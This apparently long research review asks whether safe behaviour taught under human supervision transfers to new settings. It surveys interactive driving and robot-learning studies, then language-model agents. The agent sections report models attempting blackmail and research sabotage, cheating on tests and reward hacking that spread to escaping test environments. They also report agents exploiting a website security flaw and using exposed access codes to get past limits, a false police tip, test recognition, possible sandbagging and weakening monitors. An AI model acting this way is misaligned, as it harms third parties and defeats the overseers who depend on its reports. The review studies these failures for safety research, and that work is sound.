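Plaut and colleagues recognise the problem and give the example of spots on X-rays. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry much the same risk, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good distance measure would have to place them far apart. They point out that the agent needs only the distances, not an explicit description of the states. But somebody still has to make those distances reflect danger, and much of what a person would teach the robot is where the danger changes.

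Ebtekar and Cohen's agent avoids this problem in theory. "The coin is away from the wall" is a simple description of something new, and the agent considers every computable description. A practical version would have to consider far fewer and might leave out the relevant one.

YRC-Bench suggests a more practical improvement, which is to give the raw observations to the network that decides when to ask. In 15 of the benchmark's 19 environments, networks given these observations did better than networks given only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. The networks were trained in the new environments with the expert present. A manufacturer could train one in its own varied rooms, but Danesh and colleagues didn't test whether it would then ask at the right times in a customer's home.

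Earlier teaching could also reduce the number of questions directly. Plaut and colleagues' agent starts with an empty list, and they expect data collected beforehand would help considerably. The manufacturer could fill the list by teaching the robot in several hundred rooms, so customers would have fewer questions to answer. But as with PARENTING's counts, more teaching could make the robot less likely to ask about a danger that looks familiar, such as a lit hob after lessons on a cold one.

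## How much human effort has been saved in simulated driving and on real robots?

People have taught simulated cars to drive by taking the wheel for about 15 minutes, and robot arms have learned some tasks with less than a minute of human control. These savings arise because the agents need less help as they learn in the environment where people teach them. If what they learned also applied in a new environment, they would need fewer interventions there too, but none of these studies counted interventions in new environments. The driving studies came closest to measuring this, because they tested trained cars on unfamiliar roads without a human supervisor.

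### Fifty minutes with a co-driver

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, trained a car in MetaDrive, the simulator that Tetteh and Fleming also used. Their method, HACO, gives the agent no reward. A person sits at a steering wheel and takes over when a crash looks likely, and the agent learns to prefer the person's actions to its own. At the start of each takeover it also receives a penalty:

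C = 1 − (a_agent · a_human) / (‖a_agent‖ ‖a_human‖)

where each a is a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration. The penalty is 0 if the two actions point in the same direction and 2 if they are opposite. People react late, so the agent may already be correcting its mistake when the person takes over, and this formula then penalises it only slightly. In a trial with a fixed penalty of 1, the car learned not to move at all. With no penalty, it drove straight for the edge of the road, because it had learned to provoke takeovers.

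Training took about 50 minutes. The person drove for 28% of the steps, or about 14 minutes, and took over less often as the car improved, but had to watch the whole time.

The supervised car crashed 30 times during training. A car trained with a crash penalty and SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, crashed about 2,770 times in a million steps. Most of this difference comes from the length of training, which was 33 times shorter for the supervised car. Supervision reduced the crash rate by a factor of less than three, from about 28 crashes per 10,000 steps to about 10.

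Li and colleagues used 50 road layouts for training and 50 others for testing. On the new layouts, the HACO car reached its destination in 83% of episodes and averaged 0.79 crashes per episode. The SAC car did about as well. A person driving on the training layouts succeeded in 98% of episodes and averaged 0.16 crashes. The HACO car could drive on new roads without further training, but somebody would still have to watch it. Li and colleagues don't report how the HACO car did alone on the training layouts, so its safety generalisation gap is unknown.

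### The same lesson with a keyboard

*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, introduced a simpler method called PVP. It trains a network to give the person's action a value of +1 and the agent's rejected action a value of −1. Training also spreads these values to the steps that led there, and the agent chooses the action with the highest value. The researchers trained cars with both PVP and HACO, but the person now used a keyboard.

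| Method | Steps driven by a person | Total training steps | Crashes in training | Success on new roads | Crashes per episode on new roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | none | 1,000,000 | about 2,770 | 82% | 0.73 |
| HACO, steering wheel | 8,316 | 30,000 | 30 | 83% | 0.79 |
| HACO, keyboard | 19,200 | 40,000 | 130 | 14% | 1.65 |
| PVP, keyboard | 14,600 | 40,000 | 77 | 86% | 0.90 |

HACO's success rate on new roads dropped from 83% to 14% when the person used a keyboard, even though they drove more than twice as many steps. HACO's keyboard figures appear to come from a single run, so the operator or chance may explain part of the drop. Still, 14 minutes of driving is clearly not always enough to teach a car.

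PVP was also less stressful to supervise. On a scale where 5 means the least stress, participants rated PVP 4.7 and HACO 2.3. The HACO car tended to jitter, which made it hard to tell when it was about to do something dangerous.

The success rates for PVP are probably a little too high, because Peng and colleagues tested the car at several points in training and reported the best result. The crash counts also include the human's mistakes, since a human takeover doesn't guarantee safety. A person driving alone with the keyboard crashed 39 times in 30,000 steps, or 13 times per 10,000 steps, compared with 19 per 10,000 during PVP training.

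Li and colleagues had also tried a bigger change of environment. They trained a car for ten minutes in one town of another simulator, CARLA, and tested it in a second town, where it reached its destination in only 35% of episodes. PPO, another standard algorithm, trained for 500,000 steps to HACO's 8,000 and had the same success rate, but it committed 81 safety violations per episode to HACO's 12. When Peng and colleagues later trained HACO in the first town, with a somewhat different set-up, it succeeded only 40% of the time, so the new town may not be the main reason for the low success rate.

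### Less watching

Both methods require a person to watch the entire training session. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) makes watching easier by showing the car's predicted path on screen, so the person doesn't have to guess where it is heading.

Their method also learns more from each correction. Suppose the car is heading for a parked van and the person steers left. The method records that left is better than straight on, both at the car's current position and at the next L positions on its predicted path. If L is too small, the agent learns little about the most dangerous positions, just in front of the van. If L is too large, the agent may learn to steer left where that is no longer correct. In test environments not used in training, agents taught this way learned faster than those taught with PVP.

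In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), the same three researchers, Cai, Peng and Zhou, also let the agent decide when to ask a person for help. The person supervises the first few drives in full. A network then learns to predict when the agent's action would differ enough from the person's to cause a takeover, and the agent asks for help at those moments. It asks less often as its driving becomes more like the person's.

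Cai and colleagues report a 40% improvement in takeover cost and learning efficiency over Thrifty-DAgger, a method in which the agent asks for help when it is uncertain. They also show that uncertainty can be a poor signal of when help is needed. In one drive, the car in front suddenly turned right and the person saw a need to intervene, but the uncertainty estimate gave no warning.

This approach could save much more time than a clearer display, because the person can look away between requests. But if the network fails to predict a crash, nobody is watching to prevent it. On a new road, the time saved would depend on whether the network's predictions still held.

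### Seven minutes with a real robot

*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) applies a version of PVP to a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot. A person with a joystick supervised each training run for 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes, and the whole session took less than 15 minutes.

The delivery robot learned to drive along a corridor using only camera and depth images. In 20 trials of each skill, it avoided stationary obstacles 85% of the time and a walking person 90% of the time, and it stopped correctly every time somebody suddenly stepped in front of it. A robot trained only to imitate about 2,000 steps of human driving succeeded in 50%, 45% and 60% of the same tests. The delivery robot therefore learned more from a similar amount of human input. However, by the rule of three, 20 correct emergency stops show only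 that the failure rate is below about 15%, and a 15% failure rate would be far too high for a robot that works around people.

The researchers moved the obstacles between trials but describe only one corridor, about 20 metres long. The clearest test of a new situation came from another task, in which the robot followed a person around an empty car park. During the test, the person walked off at a right angle to the robot, which had never happened in training. The four-legged robot kept up in all 20 trials, while the imitating robot failed every time. The kind of place was still familiar, however, and the test mainly measures skill, since the usual failure is losing sight of the person.

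Each robot also learned from scratch, and Peng and colleagues didn't test whether teaching one could shorten the time needed to teach the other.

### When people step in

Many of these methods treat the moment of an intervention as information about what the agent did wrong. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently people choose that moment. Two operators each watched 100 videos of failing robots five times and marked when they would intervene. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

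The robot receives a penalty of 1 for the step just before an intervention, so if the person reacts three seconds late, the penalty falls on the wrong action. GAINS therefore estimates a range of possible returns for each action instead of a single average. It chooses between actions by comparing only the lower part of each range, and so avoids actions that might go badly.

The researchers tested GAINS on four simulated tasks and two real ones, in which a UR5 arm picked up a spoon and a Franka arm inserted a USB plug. Its success rate was 22% higher than that of RLIF, a method that treats every intervention as a precise signal, and it recovered from failures up to 43% more often. These results measure how well the robot performs with imperfect human help. They don't show how many interventions the person was spared, or whether the robot would need fewer in another workplace.

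People also intervene for reasons that have little to do with danger. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight participants supervising a simulated robot in three tasks. The quality of the robot's latest action was nearly the same whether or not the participant intervened. A lack of progress over the preceding steps predicted interventions much better. But the robot was simulated, so participants had no real damage to prevent.

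This finding also casts doubt on experiments that use a program in place of a human supervisor. In Peng and colleagues' simulated tests, for example, the program took over whenever the agent chose an action that an expert would be unlikely to take. If people instead wait until the robot is stuck, counting the program's interventions could give a misleading estimate of human effort.

Teegavarapu and colleagues' own method rewards the agent for actions taken during an intervention, so the agent explores in the direction the person suggested without copying every movement. On a real Franka arm, it needed almost 30% less human effort than the comparison methods and succeeded more often. One person supervised all the training on this arm, and the saving again came within each task.

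### A program in the operator's place

In UniIntervene and UniIntervene++, a program makes most of the interventions instead of a person. In both studies, a UR7e robot arm learned five tasks, such as inserting a tube, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. Both compared their method with HIL-SERL, in which an operator watches the robot learn and corrects it with a hand controller.

In *UniIntervene* (2026), Deng, Gao and colleagues estimate how close the robot is to finishing its task as a value V between 0 and 1. The program then calculates how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected 0.005 per step:

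R = (1 − V) × Σ 0.9ⁱ × (0.005 − ΔVᵢ)

where ΔVᵢ is the change in V i steps ago and the sum covers the last eight steps. The program intervenes when its estimate of R is zero or higher. If V has been stuck at 0.4, R is 0.6 × 5.7 × 0.005 ≈ 0.017, so the program takes over. If V has been rising by 0.01 per step, R is negative and the robot carries on. After taking over, the program searches its records for a similar situation and steers the robot towards a state that led to progress before.

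UniIntervene++ learns during training which of three controllers to use. One is the robot's own policy, another guides the arm back towards a recorded demonstration, and the third follows a programmed plan for the task. The robot must periodically work without assistance so that the program can detect when the robot's policy has improved. The table shows averages over each study's five tasks.

| Method | Steps under human control, UniIntervene study | Success, UniIntervene study | Steps under human control, UniIntervene++ study | Success, UniIntervene++ study |
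|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 34.3% | 81% | 54.0% | 84% |
| UniIntervene | 14.6% | 88% | 18.8% | 84% |
| UniIntervene++ | not tested | not tested | 0.8% | 90% |

The HIL-SERL baseline varies greatly between the two studies, even on the same tasks. When the robot learned to wipe a whiteboard, the operator controlled 30.5% of the steps in one study and 63.1% in the other. A reported saving therefore depends partly on who operated the robot and how readily they intervened. UniIntervene++ has a large enough advantage to beat either baseline.

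In the longest run of UniIntervene++, the robot learned to move a ring in 131 minutes. A person controlled it for 0.3% of the steps, or roughly 24 seconds. With HIL-SERL, the share was 39%, or what would be about 51 minutes in a run of the same length. The robot also relied less on the program over time, with its own policy in control 36% of the time at first and 91% by the end, while its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

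However, the robot had assistance on 56% of its training steps across the five tasks. The program supplied nearly all of it, but somebody has to record the demonstrations and set up the plan for each task, and the intervention rate doesn't count that work. When Lin and colleagues removed the programmed plan in two of the tasks, the robot never succeeded in either.

### Stuck robots and dangerous ones

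The UniIntervene study concludes that the main burden in human-supervised robot learning is slow, unproductive exploration rather than catastrophic failure. Deng and colleagues infer this from the drop in interventions, without sorting the interventions by cause, but their conclusion fits what Teegavarapu and colleagues observed in their participants. People would therefore probably have spent much of the time saved on these robots getting them unstuck.

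The formula for R measures progress, so it can fail to reflect danger. For example, a robot might knock a glass off the table while reaching steadily for the towel. If the estimate of V doesn't account for the glass, the estimate keeps rising and the program doesn't intervene.

With UniIntervene++, the remaining human takeovers happened mostly early in training, when the inexperienced policy could enter unsafe states. The program handled the routine corrections, but a person still had to stand by for emergencies.

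### The next task

Neither UniIntervene study tested whether a robot that had learned one task needed less human help with another. In UniIntervene, the objects started in random positions, so the robot had to cope with new arrangements. But the method's records of past recoveries are specific to each task, with 120 examples for most tasks and 240 for folding a towel, so a new task would need new records. UniIntervene++ doesn't require a separate training stage for its program, but it needs a demonstration and a suitable plan.

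The break-even calculation for earlier teaching therefore still lacks a measured figure for the human hours needed in each new environment. Researchers could use Li and colleagues' driving set-up to get one, by having a person supervise a trained car and one that is just starting to learn on the 50 test layouts, then comparing the number of takeovers. Each run would last about 50 minutes, so the experiment would take little time.

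## Does safe behaviour taught in some settings carry over in language-model agents?

Safe behaviour in language-model agents can carry over to very different settings, but nobody can yet predict reliably when it will. Rewarding a model for good conduct in conversations about health also made it cheat less on coding tasks. But safety training based on ordinary chats did not stop Anthropic's Claude models from attempting blackmail in tests where they had access to email.

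A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can browse websites, run code or change records as well as answer questions. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning on a limited set of situations, and customers then use them in situations the training didn't cover. These situations vary more than those of a household robot, whose maker knows it will work in a home. For example, an agent that fills in customer records, like the one in Slutzky and colleagues' experiment, could be changing a patient's medication the next day.

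### Principles instead of labels

The supervisors of game-playing agents and robots judged single actions or short clips. A language model produces far too many answers for people to judge this way, so developers write down general principles and have models apply them. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's version, a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles, and is then trained further on feedback from a model to reinforce those principles. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, cite a follow-up in which one short principle, to do what is best for humanity, partly replaced a list of specific faults.

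Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI used a language model to write their training conversations. They gave the model descriptions of a trait, such as honesty or openness to correction, and a field, such as law or education. Fifteen traits and twelve fields give 180 combinations, and the model can write any number of conversations for each. Every conversation comes with criteria for a good answer.

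This takes very little human time per conversation. But it only works if the trained model also behaves well in situations unlike those in its training data. A badly worded principle can also affect thousands of answers before anyone notices.

### Trained in chat, tested with tools

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models failed a set of tests with fictional dilemmas. Each test gives the model tools, a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one, the model learns from company emails that the man about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can threaten to expose him.

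The researchers considered whether something in training had rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main problem was a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of chats without tools. That had been enough for models used mainly for chat. Kutasov and colleagues think that in situations the safety training didn't cover, the model fell back on patterns from its initial training text, which included science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

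A test about sabotaging cancer research supports this explanation particularly well. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Its safe behaviour was partly tied to a name that happened to be present in training, much as the CoinRun agent's goal was tied to the end wall.

The researchers also added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to some of the training chats. The models then improved slightly faster on the dilemma tests, even though the tools were useless for the requests in those chats.

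Freely downloadable models have similar trouble with tools. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested 19 of them on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks. One language model simulates the tools, and another gives the agent separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. Most requests are legitimate but incomplete. One asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without saying how much to give. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and overwrote an existing order.

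Most of these models scored between 1.2 and 1.8 for safety but above 2 for helpfulness, so incompetence with the tools can't fully explain the low safety scores. Plaut suggests that developers' safety training may not carry over to complex tasks with tools. But the experiment didn't test the same models in chat, so it can't show how much safety they lost when moving from chat to these tasks.

There are good reasons to expect safe behaviour to carry over only partly. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) compare asking a model whether it would secretly copy itself before its retirement with putting an agent in that position. The question gives all the relevant facts and two possible answers, whereas the agent has to piece the facts together from lunch plans, an email about a new release and a list of files, and no one asks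 it to choose. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that answers to such questions are poor evidence about agents and that alignment training has the same weakness, though they describe their evidence as preliminary.

### Examples and reasons

Kutasov and colleagues found that more chats can help greatly, depending on their content, so the gap does not come from the chat format alone.

The researchers first had Claude generate situations resembling the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model declined the unethical option, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. For a second set, they produced new transcripts with an extra instruction telling the model to think carefully about its role, be transparent and leave final decisions to people. They removed this instruction before training. In these transcripts the model more often explained why it was declining. A third set contained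 only chats in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice.

The table shows how often the trained models misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour in tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, model declines | 30 million tokens | 15% |
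| Similar dilemmas, model declines and explains | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, more data | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The second and third rows are the most informative comparison. The model declined in every transcript of both sets, so a difference in the action can't account for the drop from 15% to 3%. Training on the advice chats matched the best result with one twenty-eighth of the data, even though the chats contained no tools and someone other than the model faced the dilemma.

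It is less certain that the reasons made the difference, because the extra instruction changed the whole character of the responses, including how much they deferred to people. For the advice chats, the most important step was having Claude rewrite each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written principles for the model. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%. A rewrite can improve the explanation, the advice and the tone at once, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

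Another experiment isolates the effect of reasons better. Anthropic first trained models on documents that set out different values, then taught them all the same preferences about cheese. The models later expressed different preferences about literature, art and transport, each in line with the values in its documents. The cheese examples fitted both sets of values, much as the CoinRun levels fitted two goals until researchers moved the coin. With a language model, a designer can apparently remove some of this ambiguity by stating the intended reason, without building new situations. But choosing between cheeses puts no pressure on a model to ignore its values, so the experiment is weak evidence about blackmail.

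Kutasov and colleagues also tried training on documents about the constitution together with fictional stories about admirable AIs. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Almost none of the stories can have served as practice for the test, since they weren't about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

Training on dilemmas similar to those in the blackmail test lowered the blackmail rate but didn't reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Developers who train a model on a test can therefore no longer rely on that test to warn them of misbehaviour elsewhere. When Anthropic later explored a wider range of simulated workplaces, it found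 agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript.

OpenAI has adopted the idea that models should learn reasons, though it has no results to show yet. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. The new structure is meant to explain why a model should act as it does, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company is exploring training methods to help models internalise the principles, and that its current models don't fully follow them.

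### From health advice to code

The OpenAI experiment on traits offers the best evidence that good behaviour can spread from one field to others. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models with the same amount of computing, 95% of it on the same standard data. For the remaining 5%, one model received more standard data and the other received health conversations that rewarded beneficial behaviour. They then tested both models on 19 evaluations unrelated to health.

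The model with health training did better on 17 of the 19, and its average improvement across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points. Fourteen of the improvements were statistically significant, and so was one decline. Four of the results appear below, on a scale where 1 is best.

| Evaluation | Standard data only | With health training |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
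| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference could be due to chance. The first is large, but a score of 0.4 still leaves a lot of cheating. A supervisor would still need to check this model's code, even though it had learned to give careful health advice.

The reward seems to have mattered more than the subject of the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues trained on conversations from many fields, scores improved on 44 of 53 evaluations. When they kept those conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, scores did not improve significantly on any of the ten evaluations they checked.

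A model can also score better on safety tests by refusing more requests, just as the simulated racing cars avoided crashes by barely moving. The model trained in many fields did refuse more often than the ordinary model: 23.9% versus 13.2% of requests in the alignment tests, and 2.7% versus 1.5% of everyday requests. But on requests that neither model refused, it still did better than the ordinary model in 19 of 20 evaluations, including one about deceptive use of tools, which the training hadn't covered.

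The gains were smaller on the 16 of the 53 evaluations that drew on actual user traffic, where the average improvement was 3.6 points. The average over all 53 was 9.1, so the other 37 must have improved by an average of about 11.5. The two groups measure different things, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is a reason to expect smaller gains from the training in ordinary use than in purpose-built tests.

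Jagadeesh and colleagues suspect that training changes general traits of the model, which then affect its behaviour everywhere. In earlier studies, narrow training in bad behaviour had led to broad misbehaviour, and they wanted to know whether narrow training in good behaviour could lead to broadly good behaviour. However, scores on different alignment tests are only weakly correlated across OpenAI's models, with an average correlation of about 0.11. A shared trait could explain some of the transfer, but many tests must also depend on other things.

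Bad behaviour learned by accident can also spread to new settings. In 2026 Anthropic found faults in more than 10% of its reinforcement learning environments, including ones that let a model earn reward by cheating. The company then deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* (2026). In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other systems and altered its own reward function. Before this training, it did nothing comparable. Good behaviour that spreads from a few settings saves human time, but people may need some of that time to audit the other settings, because bad behaviour learned in one of them can spread too.

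### After further training

Language models go through many rounds of training, and every update could undo safe behaviour learned earlier. Studies of chat models had found that even harmless further training can make them less safe. Plaut expected the same for agents with tools but found that they kept most of their safe behaviour.

The experiment used four small models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Since they were unsafe on ToolEmu to begin with, Plaut first trained them to be safe and then trained them to be helpful. The method, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of transcripts for the same task and makes the higher-scoring one more likely relative to the other. Persistence is the share of the safety gain that remains:

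persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

Suppose safety training alone leads to a score of 2.4, helpfulness training alone to 1.4, and safety followed by helpfulness to 2.2. Safety training's advantage over helpfulness training alone has then fallen from 1.0 to 0.8, so its persistence is 80%. In the experiment, persistence averaged 84% and ranged from 64% to about 100% across models. When the order was reversed, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain remained after safety training.

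This measures whether safe behaviour lasts through further training, not whether it applies in a new environment. But Plaut trained the models on half of the tasks and tested them on the other half, so the safety gains also carried over to new tasks of the same kind. Plaut also scored each trained model with an evaluator not used in its training, which makes it less likely that the models had merely learned one evaluator's quirks.

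Safety may have survived only because the helpfulness training was weak. Plaut doubts this but couldn't rule it out. The result also comes from only one benchmark and one training method. Jagadeesh and colleagues found something similar when they trained models to give bad medical advice. A model with their trait training got worse at health questions but lost only 0.08 on the general misalignment test, while a model without reinforcement learning lost 0.36. They can't tell whether the trait training or reinforcement learning in general made the difference.

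In Plaut's experiment, safer agents were less helpful, even when trained for both at once. The metformin task shows one reason. After safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B asked the user to confirm the new dosage instead of guessing it. That is clearly the right thing to do, but when an agent becomes safer by asking more questions, users have to answer them, which offsets some of the human time saved in training.

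### On real websites

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on outside websites during tests and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that, in most cases, a model met an obstacle and worked around it instead of stopping. One model got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a security flaw in the server and used it to finish the calculation. Others submitted real forms, or used access codes that the websites had left visible to reach paid data.

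Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. It was doing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and had been told not to log in or share personal information, but its instructions didn't mention submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was making up example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. The police's filters marked the tip as spam in July, and Anthropic discovered it at the end of September.

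Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the company judged these cases to have had "minimal real-world impact". They still suggest that safe behaviour transfers poorly, because a capable model should not need a specific rule against inventing a witness to a murder.

In July Anthropic had discovered more serious incidents, the earliest from April, in which models attacked real computer systems during hacking tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. One model attacked a real company's website in four runs. According to Anthropic, the models had gone through their usual safety training but ran without the external filters and monitoring that protect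 released versions. Their behaviour might have been acceptable in a simulation, but the training didn't make them stop when the evidence pointed to a real network.

Such reports don't give a failure rate, since they don't show how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. Controlled tests suggest that rule-breaking isn't rare under pressure. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates between 7.8% and 14.1% for five leading models on hacking tasks.

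### Tests that a model can recognise

Developers rely on tests to check whether safe behaviour has carried over, but a model may be able to tell the tests from ordinary use. In the absent-supervisor gridworld, PARENTING agents avoided the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, but a language model could learn to behave well only when it detects signs of a test.

Anthropic's 2026 risk report describes cases in which its models recognised a test and changed their behaviour. The company says this may happen more often than researchers can detect, Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model might also deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous abilities, for example to increase its chances of release.

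The rule of three covers only situations like those tested, so if a model acts differently when it recognises a test, even a million flawless tests establish no upper limit on its failure rate in ordinary use. Jagadeesh and colleagues' evaluations based on real traffic help because their prompts resemble the ones people send, but the researchers acknowledge that test awareness may still partly explain their results.

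The alternative is to watch agents while they work, and people can't do this alone. Anthropic's search for cases like those it found in July covered 481 million transcripts. A person reading one every second, day and night, would need about 15 years to finish. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that Anthropic now uses to recognise when a model is trying to escape a test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It does much the same job as the Pong blocker, and it also has to recognise dangers in settings its makers didn't foresee.

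Many developers also use one language model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. If automated monitors miss more, people will have to check more of the agents' work or accept that some failures will go unnoticed for months, as the false tip in Philadelphia did.
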